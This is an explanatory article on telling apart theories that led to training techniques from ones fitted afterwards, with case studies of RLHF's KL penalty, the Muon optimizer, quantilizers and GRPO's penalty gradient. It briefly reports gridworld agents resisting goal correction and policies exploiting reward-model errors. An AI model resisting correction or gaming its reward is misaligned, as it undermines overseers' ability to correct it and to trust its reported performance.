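# Diagnostic tests for retrofitted formal justifications of training techniques

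## What a formal justification claims, and what it means to retrofit one

A formal justification is a theorem, derivation or mathematical model that researchers offer as the reason a training technique works. Many techniques for training AI models come with one. Sometimes researchers work out the mathematics first and build the technique from it, but sometimes engineers find that a technique works and the mathematics is fitted to it later. The published papers can look the same in both cases, because a paper can present its derivation before its experiments regardless of which came first.

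One example is the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers use to train a language model against a reward learned from human preferences. A model trained on the reward alone tends to drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this penalty at OpenAI on a version of GPT-2. Three years later Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, remarked that few people understood the motivation for the penalty, and supplied a derivation. They showed that training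 with the penalty amounts to treating the original model as a prior belief and updating it on the evidence of the reward.

The mathematics is correct, but that does not settle what it contributes. It might record how someone thought of the penalty, explain why penalized models write better, or help engineers choose the size of the penalty. It might also be an elegant redescription of a technique that works for other reasons.

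### Three questions that come apart

The origin question is whether the theory led the method's designers to the method. This is a historical question, so dates and drafts are relevant evidence. The explanation question is whether the method works for the reason the theory gives. That is a causal claim, so testing it requires experiments. The guidance question is whether users can learn from the theory what to set, change or avoid.

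One answer does not settle the others. A theory can come before a method and lead directly to it, yet be wrong about why the method works. Suppose an engineer believes, because of a theorem, that networks with small weights learn faster, and writes a training rule that shrinks the weights at every step. The rule works, but someone later gets the same benefit by keeping the weights at full size and enlarging the training steps to match. The shrinking had helped only by making each step larger relative to the weights.

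Suppose a bug in the data-loading code adds a little noise to every training image, and the team keeps it because accuracy goes up. Later, a mathematician shows that such noise penalizes models whose answers change abruptly between similar images, and calculates how much noise suits a data set of a given size. The calculation proves correct on data sets that nobody had tried. The theory played no part in the discovery, but it explains why the noise helps and how much to add.

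A justification can also offer explanation without guidance, or the reverse. A correct explanation may depend on a quantity that nobody can measure in a real network, which leaves users with nothing to set. And a false picture can yield a good rule, as when navigators find their position at sea by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth.

A retrofitted justification is a formal justification built after the technique was known to work, and shaped to fit it. A justification is not flawed just because it came after the technique, as the theorem about noisy images did. The shaping weakens the evidence, because an author who knows which method the derivation must produce can adjust the assumptions, the idealized version of the algorithm and the quantity to be bounded until it does. Several incompatible derivations may all produce the same method.

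These differences matter in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because researchers disagree about how much the formal theory of agents has helped train models. The forum essay *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety* (Davidmanheim, 2023) argues that foundational research is useful for "prosaic" alignment, which is work on systems built with current machine learning. A claim like that rests on case histories. A theory that led to a good training method deserves credit as a source of ideas even if it later proves false, but a retrofitted theory, however good its mathematics, deserves no credit for the method if it neither explains the method nor guides its use.

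*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) appears to be a recent case of theory that came before the technique. It defines a change to an agent's reward that removes the incentive to resist having its goals updated. In gridworlds (small simulated boards), standard training produced agents that resisted correction, and the transformed reward fixed this. These results don't show whether the theory explains or guides anything in a large language model. *How theory can help AI safety* suggests that theory could provide guidance by showing what not to attempt. Chaos theory gives a strong reason not to attempt a weather forecast one month ahead, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, might give similar reasons not to build certain systems.

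Safety arguments also rely on particular derivations. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites the Bayesian account of the KL penalty as a "nice fact" about fine-tuning, since it suggests that RLHF may act like updating the original model on an observation. But it adds that, in practice, an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. Anyone who uses the Bayesian account to reason about a trained model therefore needs to answer the explanation question for the actual training run.

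### The machine-learning terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent uses the gradient unchanged, while the popular optimizer Adam rescales the step for each parameter based on that parameter's recent gradients. The step size is a hyperparameter, which is a number or option set by the person training the model rather than learned from data. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component of a method to measure what that component contributes.

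In RLHF, the language model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi$. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible completion $y$. Human labelers compare completions of the same prompt, and a preference pair consists of the completion they chose and the one they rejected. (Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four.) A second network, the reward model, is trained on many such comparisons to give any completion a score $r(x,y)$. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed model that is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began.

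For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, weighted by $P$, of the logarithm of how much more probable each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. If the reference model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the trained policy answers "yes" with probability 0.9, the divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a true distance, though Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners often call it one. RLHF normally puts the policy first, which penalizes the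 policy for favoring text to which the reference model gives a very low probability.

The KL-regularized objective of RLHF puts these pieces together. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts from a collection $D$, and the inner one averages the reward over completions that the policy itself generates. The hyperparameter $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from that model to increase reward.

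In the yes-or-no example, let "yes" earn a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0, with $\beta$ = 1. A policy that always answers "yes" earns the full reward but loses 0.69 to the drift penalty, for a total of 0.31. Answering "yes" nine times in ten scores 0.53. The best possible policy answers "yes" with probability 0.73 and scores 0.62. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the best policy's probability of "yes" rises above 0.9999, and with no penalty it is exactly 1. Korbak and colleagues call this failure distribution collapse, in which the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text.

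The Bayesian derivation starts from a formula for that best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take logarithms, solve for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective means bringing the divergence from $\pi^*$ down to zero. And $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, a prior multiplied by the weight of the evidence. In the example the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the evidence favors "yes" by $e$ to 1, which gives 2.718/3.718, or 0.73 again.

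This derivation cannot have led Ziegler and colleagues to the penalty, since they used the penalty three years earlier. They gave practical reasons for it: it keeps the output varied, holds the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and, in their style tasks, keeps the text coherent and on topic. They also said they were following Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), whose *Sequence Tutor* had taken the same objective from KL control, a branch of control theory, and applied it to networks that composed melodies and designed molecules. The equivalence with Bayesian inference was also known before 2022, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes, from work that treats control as a form of inference. The penalty therefore did have an early source in theory, but later authors cite a different paper for it.

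Korbak and colleagues go beyond the algebra and argue that the divergence term accounts for RLHF's success. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning degenerates without the term, while a method that minimizes a divergence without being reinforcement learning does about as well as RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a different reason for the penalty, which is that a policy may exploit errors in the reward model. Both reasons could hold at once, but they would have different implications if the reward model were flawless. The textbook's reason would no longer apply, whereas Korbak and colleagues would still want the penalty to keep the language model from producing only its single best sentence. They also concede that the Bayesian account does not explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, as other researchers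 had found.

They acknowledge that the Bayesian view so far offers "limited guidance" on choices such as hyperparameters. Ziegler and colleagues had already met this difficulty in practice. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a target divergence.

### Mathiness, and speculation presented as explanation

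Doubts about justifications of this kind go back at least to 2018, when Lipton and Steinhardt wrote *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, a polemic for a workshop of debates about machine learning. The paper describes four bad habits, two of which directly concern formal justifications.

One is speculation presented as explanation. Their main example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors wrote in 2015 that it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", which is roughly how the distribution of those signals changes as the network learns. They never specified how to measure the change, and later work suggested the explanation was inaccurate. By then other authors were repeating it as a well-known fact.

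The other habit is mathiness, a word that Lipton and Steinhardt took from the economist Paul Romer. It means a mixture of prose and symbols in which the formal claim does not quite support the informal one. The paper that introduced the Adam optimizer contains a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Adam's strong experimental results did not depend on it. Steinhardt admits to a similarly decorative theorem, and Lipton recalls an experienced colleague's advice that a paper needed more equations because they impress reviewers.

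Lipton and Steinhardt give examples but no count, and they disclaim any attempt at balance, so their essay shows that respected papers have these habits but not how common the habits are. They suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or to get a system working. This question addresses explanation and guidance, but not origin.

A correct proof is a weaker sign of effort now than it was in 2018. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, observes that AI systems now produce formally verified proofs of celebrated open problems, and that the effort needed to produce a correct proof is falling toward zero. Someone who wants a sound theorem for a method that already works can get one far more easily, and its soundness has no bearing on whether the method works for the reason given.

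### The six tests

Only the researchers who gave an explanation can say whether they would rely on it, so the following tests use evidence that an outsider can collect.

1. Date the theory, the code and the first good result, and see which came first.
2. Compare the algorithm that the theory justifies with the one that actually runs.
3. Check whether the theory narrows the choice of hyperparameters or leaves users to find them by trial.
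4. Ask whether the theory predicts the conditions under which the method fails.
5. Destroy the property that the theory credits, keep the rest, and measure whether the benefit survives.
6. Look at whether practitioners keep to the theory when experiments disagree with it.

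## Dating the theory, the code and the first result

The origin question is historical, so it is natural to begin by finding when someone first stated the theory, when someone first had working code for the method, and when the method first gave a good result. A theory that came last can't have led anyone to the method, and one that came first could have done so only if it reached the people who built the method.

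It helps to write down exactly what counts as the theory and the method before looking anything up. Most training techniques combine several choices, some of which can be much older than the combination.

Some dated records are better evidence than others. Preprint servers keep every version of a paper, and the first is the one to read because authors often add theory, related work and acknowledgments in revisions. Code repositories date every change, but programmers can set those dates themselves. The hosting site's record of when the code arrived is harder to fake. A training log is better still if it includes a copy of the code that ran. Social media posts often appear weeks before the paper, but their authors can delete them, so an archived copy is useful.

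The designers' own accounts of how they got the idea are also evidence. Only they can give direct evidence about what influenced them, but they may misremember, and they have reputations to protect. Their accounts are more credible if they wrote them soon after the event, or if they give up credit they could have claimed.

Once the dates are in order, the last step is to look for a causal path. A citation shows only that the authors knew of an earlier paper by the time they published, which may be long after they built the method. A shared author is better evidence. The best evidence is testimony that a particular thing, such as an equation or a piece of code, passed from one group to the other. If the theory came first but no path turns up, the answer to the origin question is "unknown".

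### Muon's update

Muon is an optimizer for the weight matrices in a network's hidden layers. Keller Jordan announced it in October 2024. Some of the largest language models have since been trained with it, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 (Huang, 2026, *Muon as a Residual Connection*). Muon suits this test because its designers worked largely in public and left dated records of most steps.

The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix of the same shape. Muon keeps a decaying sum of recent gradients, called the momentum, as many optimizers do. Ordinary gradient descent with momentum would subtract a multiple of that sum from the weights. Muon first replaces it with the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix, which is a matrix whose rows (or columns) are all perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Li and Hong (2025), in *A Note on the Convergence of Muon*, write the update in essentially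 this form:

$$B_t = \mu B_{t-1} + G_t$$

$$O_t = \arg\min_{O}\left\{\|O - B_t\|_F : O^\top O = I \ \text{or}\ OO^\top = I\right\}$$

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, O_t$$

Here $G_t$ is the gradient, $B_t$ the momentum, $W_t$ the weights and $\eta$ the step size. $\mu$ sets how slowly the contribution of old gradients decays. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so "nearest" means nearest in ordinary Euclidean distance.

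The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as $B = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ each supply a set of perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the amounts by which $B$ stretches a vector along each direction. The nearest semi-orthogonal matrix to $B$ is $UV^\top$, which has the same directions but with every singular value set to 1. If the momentum has singular values 3 and 0.1, an ordinary momentum update would move the weights thirty times as far along one direction as along the other, while Muon moves them equally far along both.

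Computing that decomposition at every training step takes too long. Muon instead uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses only matrix multiplication and so runs quickly on graphics processors. The simplest version repeatedly replaces a matrix $X$ with $\tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^\top X$. This leaves the directions unchanged and applies the function $\tfrac{3}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}s^3$ to each singular value $s$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses a different polynomial that brings singular values close to 1 faster but doesn't converge to 1.

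### The theories that came before

The theory that people most often attach to Muon is steepest descent under the spectral norm. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, or the most by which it can stretch any vector. The theory takes the change in loss from a small update $\Delta W$ to be roughly

$$\langle G, \Delta W\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Delta W\|^2,$$

where the first term is the drop that the gradient promises, and the second is a penalty for moving too far, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. If the penalty uses the Frobenius norm, the best update is a multiple of $-G$, which is ordinary gradient descent. If it uses the spectral norm, the best update is a multiple of $-UV^\top$, with $U$ and $V$ now taken from the gradient. That is because the spectral norm charges only for the largest singular value. Raising all the others to the same level costs nothing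 extra and lowers the first term further.

David Carlson and colleagues published this idea in 2015, nine years before Muon. They applied it first to restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network, and then to deep networks. According to *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024), in the second paper Carlson's group noticed that the spectral norm gives natural upper bounds on a network's loss and derived the update from that. They also found a way to approximate the decomposition with little compute and trained small networks considerably faster. If "the method" means orthogonalizing a layer's gradient, the theory, the code and the first good result all date from 2015, and by this account the theory came first.

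Carlson's optimizers were close to Muon, but they had no momentum, which Jordan's group found necessary for the best results, and they didn't use a Newton–Schulz iteration.

A second line of work started from different mathematics. Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, presented an optimizer of that name that multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built up from past gradients. Their justification was a proof that the method converges on convex problems. The update is

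$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, L_t^{-1/4}\, G_t\, R_t^{-1/4},$$

where $L_t$ accumulates $GG^\top$ over training and $R_t$ accumulates $G^\top G$.

The closest ancestor of Muon's code is Orthogonal-SGDM, which Tuddenham, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2022) based on yet another theory in *Orthogonalising gradients to speed up neural network optimisation*. They reasoned that a layer wastes capacity when its components learn similar things, so they pushed the components in perpendicular directions. To do this, they replaced the gradient with $UV^\top$, exactly as spectral descent does, and then applied momentum. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the method raised one network's accuracy from 79.1% to 87.1% with untuned settings. With settings that others had carefully tuned for ordinary momentum, it scored 90.2%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary momentum. The researchers also doubted that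 an exact decomposition was needed, and suggested that a fast, approximate orthogonalization would make the method practical for larger networks.

The two theories have little in common but lead to the same update, so someone who saw only the update could not tell which theory it came from.

At the end of September 2024, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, connected Shampoo to spectral descent. They switched off Shampoo's accumulation, so that $L_t = GG^\top$ and $R_t = G^\top G$ for the current gradient $G$. Each of the two multiplications then scales a singular value $s$ by $s^{-1/2}$, so $s$ becomes $s^{-1/2} \cdot s \cdot s^{-1/2} = 1$. The resulting update is $UV^\top$, the steepest-descent update under the spectral norm. An appendix lists ways to compute it, including a Newton–Schulz iteration.

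Bernstein and Newhouse's theory is a retrofitted justification of Shampoo. When it appeared, Shampoo was six years old and a variant had just won a competition for training algorithms. The theory was also visibly shaped to fit, since the equivalence holds only after removing Shampoo's averaging, which people use in practice. Bernstein and Newhouse say the precise role of that averaging is perhaps still an open problem. But the same theory came before Muon and helped produce it, so a theory is retrofitted only in relation to a particular method, and a justification fitted to one method can contribute to a later one.

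### From a draft to a speed record

Jordan was running the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), an entry in an index of open-source software, preserves the contest's notes. In June 2024 the record was 31.4 minutes. On October 4 Jordan posted the definition of the new optimizer, Muon, on X. The notes list a record of 24.9 minutes for that day and name Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein as contributors, but they include no training log for it. The first Muon record with a log came on October 11, at 22.3 minutes.

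Jordan's write-up from later that year, *Muon: An optimizer for hidden layers in neural networks*, gives a different date, October 15, for the switch from AdamW (a common variant of Adam) to Muon. It reports a 35% gain in speed from the switch. The first log is in a folder with October 10 in its name, so October 15 is probably a mistake. The discrepancy doesn't matter here, because Bernstein and Newhouse's paper came before all the candidate dates.

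That paper and Jordan's post appeared only a few days apart, so their dates are weak evidence of whether the theory or the optimizer came first. Jordan's group could have had a working optimizer before the preprint appeared, or Bernstein could have told them about the theory long before he wrote it up. However, Jordan's group described what happened.

In his write-up, Jordan says that Bernstein and Newhouse sent him their paper, which recommends Newton–Schulz, and that Bernstein had been posting on X about spectral steepest descent for several months before Muon existed. According to the contest notes, Bernstein's draft "caused us to experiment with various Newton-Schulz iterations" as the way to orthogonalize. The same passage appears in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, an index entry for an offshoot of the project whose copy of the notes stops at the records of November 10, 2024. Jordan's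 group had therefore credited the draft in writing within about five weeks of the first record, before Muon was famous enough for the credit to matter much.

Bernstein and Newhouse write in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (October 2024) that a variant of their methods set speed records for training NanoGPT.

*Old Optimizer, New Norm* also thanks Jordan for helpful conversations, but this is weak evidence of contact before October. The current text is a revision, since it mentions something its authors learned only after posting the first version, and the thanks may also have been added later.

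### Why the verdict on Muon is mixed

The theory came before Muon, and the path from one to the other is well documented, but that does not show that the method came straight out of the theory. Both of Jordan's accounts credit Bernstein and Newhouse most directly with the Newton–Schulz iteration, a numerical recipe from an appendix. The recipe gives a fast way to compute $UV^\top$ but no reason for wanting it. It still mattered a great deal because, according to the notes, the optimizer would have been too slow to be useful with a full decomposition.

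Most of the other choices came from trial and error, much of it in an earlier contest to train networks quickly on CIFAR-10.

| Part of Muon | Source, by the designers' own account |
|---|---|
| Orthogonalizing the update | Not stated directly; Bernstein's posts on spectral descent came earlier |
| Newton–Schulz iteration | Bernstein and Newhouse's draft |
| Applying momentum before orthogonalizing | Experiments |
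| The particular polynomial | Experiments, plus Bernstein's advice that an early version could be better tuned |
| Low-precision (16-bit) arithmetic | Experiments |
| Treating a transformer's query, key and value matrices separately | Vlado Boza's experiments |
| Using AdamW for the embedding layer | Experiments; theory also suggests different treatment |
| Using AdamW for the output layer | Experiments; theory gives no such reason |

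The top row matters most, but the accounts leave it open. The contest notes describe trying various iterations "as the orthogonalization method for this optimizer", which could mean that Jordan's group already had an orthogonalizing optimizer and wanted a faster way to run it. The phrase could also loosely describe work that began with the draft. Bernstein and Newhouse describe the record-setting optimizer as a variant of their own methods, which fits the second reading slightly better, but they may not have known what Jordan's group already had.

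Jordan's write-up doesn't rely much on the theory as a reason, either. Jordan asks why orthogonalizing the update is a good idea and says that one valid answer would be "It just is OK?", citing a 2020 paper in which Noam Shazeer attributed the success of some new network layers to "divine benevolence". Jordan then gives a motivation based on Bernstein and Newhouse's analysis of Shampoo, and after that reports from inspecting real updates that those produced by Adam and ordinary momentum for transformers (the networks behind language models) are nearly low-rank, meaning that a few directions dominate. Jordan speculates that orthogonalizing gives more weight to rare directions that are small but important. Someone who had derived the method from a theorem would probably have presented the theorem first.

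Theory appears to have contributed to Muon without determining its whole design. There is good evidence that theorists supplied the fast iteration, weaker evidence that they supplied the idea of orthogonalizing, and good evidence that most of the rest came from experiments. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the whole optimizer came from theory would hide these differences.

The later theories are easier to date. Li and Hong posted a convergence proof in February 2025, four months after the first record. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* starts from the observation that Muon works well but its theoretical foundation "remains less understood", then derives Muon with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) as a method for keeping the spectral norm within a limit. Huang counts seven existing interpretations and adds an eighth, in which Muon acts like the shortcut connections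 that let a signal skip a layer. Of the seven, only spectral steepest descent came before the method. The others include accounts based on curvature, optimal transport and learning from rare examples, though Jordan's remark about rare directions anticipated the last.

People have derived the same update in many ways, as one would expect when everyone knows the result in advance. This doesn't make the later accounts wrong, and experiments on what makes Muon work may yet favor one of them.

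A derivation published after an optimizer was invented can still contribute a setting to its code. In *Deriving Muon*, Bernstein proposed scaling each update by the square root of the ratio of the matrix's two dimensions. The widely used PyTorch library now offers that rule as an option. Its default is Jordan's original rule, which is similar but doesn't let the factor fall below 1.

### The KL penalty, and whether quantilizers had a part in it

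Whether theory preceded the KL penalty in RLHF depends on which theory one dates. KL control did precede it. Emanuel Todorov, Bert Kappen and others developed KL control in the 2000s as a way to steer a system while penalizing departures from its uncontrolled behavior, measured by KL divergence. It reached Ziegler and colleagues through *Sequence Tutor*, which Jaques and colleagues posted in 2016 and published at a conference in 2017, so citations give both years. Each step has a date and an acknowledgment, so in this case the theory did lead to the method, through one intermediary.

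Ziegler's group seem to have taken over the formula more than the theory, since the reasons they gave for the penalty were practical ones.

The Bayesian reading is harder to date. Korbak and colleagues' paper came too late to have led to the penalty, but the equivalence it relies on was older. A paper's date is only the latest time at which its theory could have arisen. The argument that the equivalence accounts for RLHF's success was new in 2022, and only that argument counts as retrofitted.

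In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Quantilizers*, an early proposal from AI safety research for limiting how hard a system optimizes. Taylor worried that a system that picks the highest-scoring action will find any errors in the score. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a person might do, and a fraction $q$. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top ones that together make up a share $q$ of the base distribution's probability, and picks among them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

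This guarantees that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So the expected amount of any harm, including one that nobody thought to measure, also grows by at most a factor of $1/q$.

A quantilizer resembles the KL penalty in that both start from a trusted distribution and allow only limited movement away from it to raise a score. If the top actions make up exactly a share $q$ of the base distribution, the quantilizer's KL divergence from it is $\ln(1/q)$.

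The guarantee does not carry over to a KL penalty, however. Suppose that the base distribution gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 takes that action at most once in ten thousand times, and its KL divergence from the base is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Another policy with the same divergence could take the disastrous action 38% of the time if it otherwise behaved like the base. KL divergence is an average, so limiting it does not rule out a very large increase in the probability of one action. Anyone who borrowed the penalty from Taylor to get the guarantee would therefore not have obtained it.

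Taylor's paper predates *Sequence Tutor* by some months, so the dates allow it to be a source. The reference lists are the place to look for a connection, especially the citations for the penalty itself. Ziegler's group cites Jaques and colleagues, who in turn cite work on KL control, which is older than quantilizers, so the penalty's history can be traced without Taylor's paper.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, had earlier written a paper with MIRI researchers and may well have known about quantilizers. But that wouldn't show that the penalty came from them, and the penalty has a documented source elsewhere. On this evidence, quantilizers deserve credit as an independent and slightly earlier statement of a similar aim, but not as an origin of the penalty.

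### How dating goes wrong

Papers present ideas in a tidier order than they arose. The biologist Peter Medawar complained in 1963 that the standard scientific paper misrepresents the thinking behind it, and this is also true of machine learning papers. Later accounts simplify the history further. A year after Muon appeared, Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* that Bernstein and Newhouse, together with Jordan's group, had initially introduced Muon as steepest descent under the spectral norm. That is a reasonable one-line summary, but it leaves out the trial and error, so someone who relied on it would give the theory too much credit. It is better to consult the earliest records, and to prefer notes and logs to papers.

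The opposite mistake is to call a theory retrofitted because it was private. If Bernstein had explained spectral descent to Jordan privately and neither had mentioned it afterwards, an outsider would see an optimizer in October 2024 and derivations from 2025 onward, and would naturally conclude that the theory came later. This must happen fairly often in companies, where a derivation can sit in an internal document for years while the public uses the resulting product. Methods found by automated search are easier to judge, since the search program had no private theory. For other methods, a theory's late publication is good evidence that it played no role in the method's origin only if the designers had a reason to publish it earlier, or if they say they didn't have it.

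The third mistake is to assume that earlier work influenced later work. Orthogonal-SGDM used nearly the same update as Muon two and a half years earlier, with public code, and the paper called for the fast approximation that Muon later supplied. Yet Jordan does not count it as a source in his write-up. He notes that nobody had cited the paper before, and guesses that this was because the method lost to well-tuned momentum in its best experimental setup. Carlson's work is a similar case, since Jordan added the discussion of it only in 2025. But Bernstein and Newhouse had cited Carlson in 2024, so some influence may have reached Muon through them.

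Bernstein and Newhouse adapted the Newton–Schulz iteration from an equation in a textbook. After posting their paper, they found out that Zdislav Kovarik had published the iteration in 1970, and Åke Björck and C. Bowie in 1971.

One way to guard against this mistake is to look for a detail that the designers would have been unlikely to find on their own. An odd constant, unusual notation or a copied error can connect two pieces of work more convincingly than a general resemblance. In Muon's case, that detail is the Newton–Schulz iteration. Shampoo's existing implementations used a different iteration and Orthogonal-SGDM used a full decomposition, but the draft that Bernstein sent to Jordan recommended Newton–Schulz.

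## Whether the justified algorithm is the one that runs

A theorem about a training method applies only to the algorithm in its statement, and only where its assumptions hold. The program people run often differs. A programmer may have replaced an exact calculation with a fast approximation, or held constant a setting that must shrink for the proof to hold. So even a theory that predates the method and was known to its designers can describe an algorithm that nobody runs.

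The check has two steps. The first is to compare the theorem with the code line by line, including the update rule, the data each update uses, the settings the proof allows, and the proof's assumptions about the loss. This nearly always turns up differences, because proofs simplify, but most may be harmless.

The second step is a repair experiment, in which the researcher changes the running code to satisfy the theory and measures whether results improve. For a fair comparison, the researcher changes nothing else and tunes the hyperparameters separately for both versions, since a repair can shift the best step size or penalty strength. An improvement suggests that the theory describes something the program needed. If results stay the same, the method's success probably doesn't depend on the guarantee. Worse results are harder to interpret, because the theory may be about the wrong kind of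 problem or the repair may have damaged something else.

### GRPO's KL penalty

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024, and many developers now use it to train language models on problems with checkable answers. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses and a checker gives each one a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response,

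$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in responses with a positive advantage, while lowering it in the others. It also penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model, and the usual justification for that penalty is the KL-regularized objective of RLHF.

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so the code estimates it from the responses that the policy has just written. Two estimators are common. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

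$$\text{K1} = -\log u, \qquad \text{K3} = u - 1 - \log u.$$

Both are unbiased, meaning their averages over many samples from the policy approach the true divergence. GRPO uses k3, which is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. GRPO also adds the penalty directly to the loss and lets the software differentiate it, whereas earlier RLHF systems subtracted it from the reward.

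The trouble is that an unbiased estimate of a quantity can have a biased gradient. A change in the policy affects the average penalty in two ways. It changes the penalty on any given response, and it also changes how often the policy writes that response. For any estimator $\hat K$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\hat K] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla \hat K] + \mathbb{E}[\hat K\, \nabla \log \pi(y)].$$

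Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so a penalty in the loss supplies only the first term. Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number and adjusts the probabilities of the responses, so a penalty in the reward supplies only the second. For K1 the first term averages to zero, so K1 gives the correct gradient in the reward but adds only noise in the loss.

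A yes-or-no example shows the size of the error. The reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and the policy does so with probability $p$. The true gradient of the divergence with respect to $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, while K3 in the loss gives an average gradient of $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p}\right)$. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained language models with all four combinations of estimator and position. The table lists their results beside the gradients from the example.

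| Penalty | Gradient at $p$ = 0.6 | Gradient at $p$ = 0.9 | Training by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | 0.405 | 2.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.011 | −2.25 | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.417 | 4.44 | Stable |

GRPO's version is nearly right while the policy stays close to the reference model, but it is twice as large as it should be at 0.9 and more than ten times as large at 0.99. It is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, so GRPO has a working penalty, though a different one from the penalty in its justification. K3 in the reward has the wrong sign in this example and would push the policy away from the reference model, which may partly explain why those runs collapsed.

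Shah and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They tried values of $\beta$, the penalty's strength, from 0.05 to 1. They then tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems, and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions to see whether the training carried over to other subjects. At $\beta$ = 0.05, Qwen with K1 in the reward beat Qwen with GRPO's version by an average of 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on the science subjects. (These are relative improvements, not percentage points.) For Llama, the gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science.

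An experiment in the appendix comes closer to testing the repair alone. It keeps K3 in the loss and adds it to the reward too, which restores the missing half of the gradient. After 150 steps on Qwen, this version beat GRPO's, as did both versions that used K1 with a correct gradient. It had the best results of any version on the science questions. All three ways of satisfying the theory helped, so the improvement is unlikely to be specific to K1.

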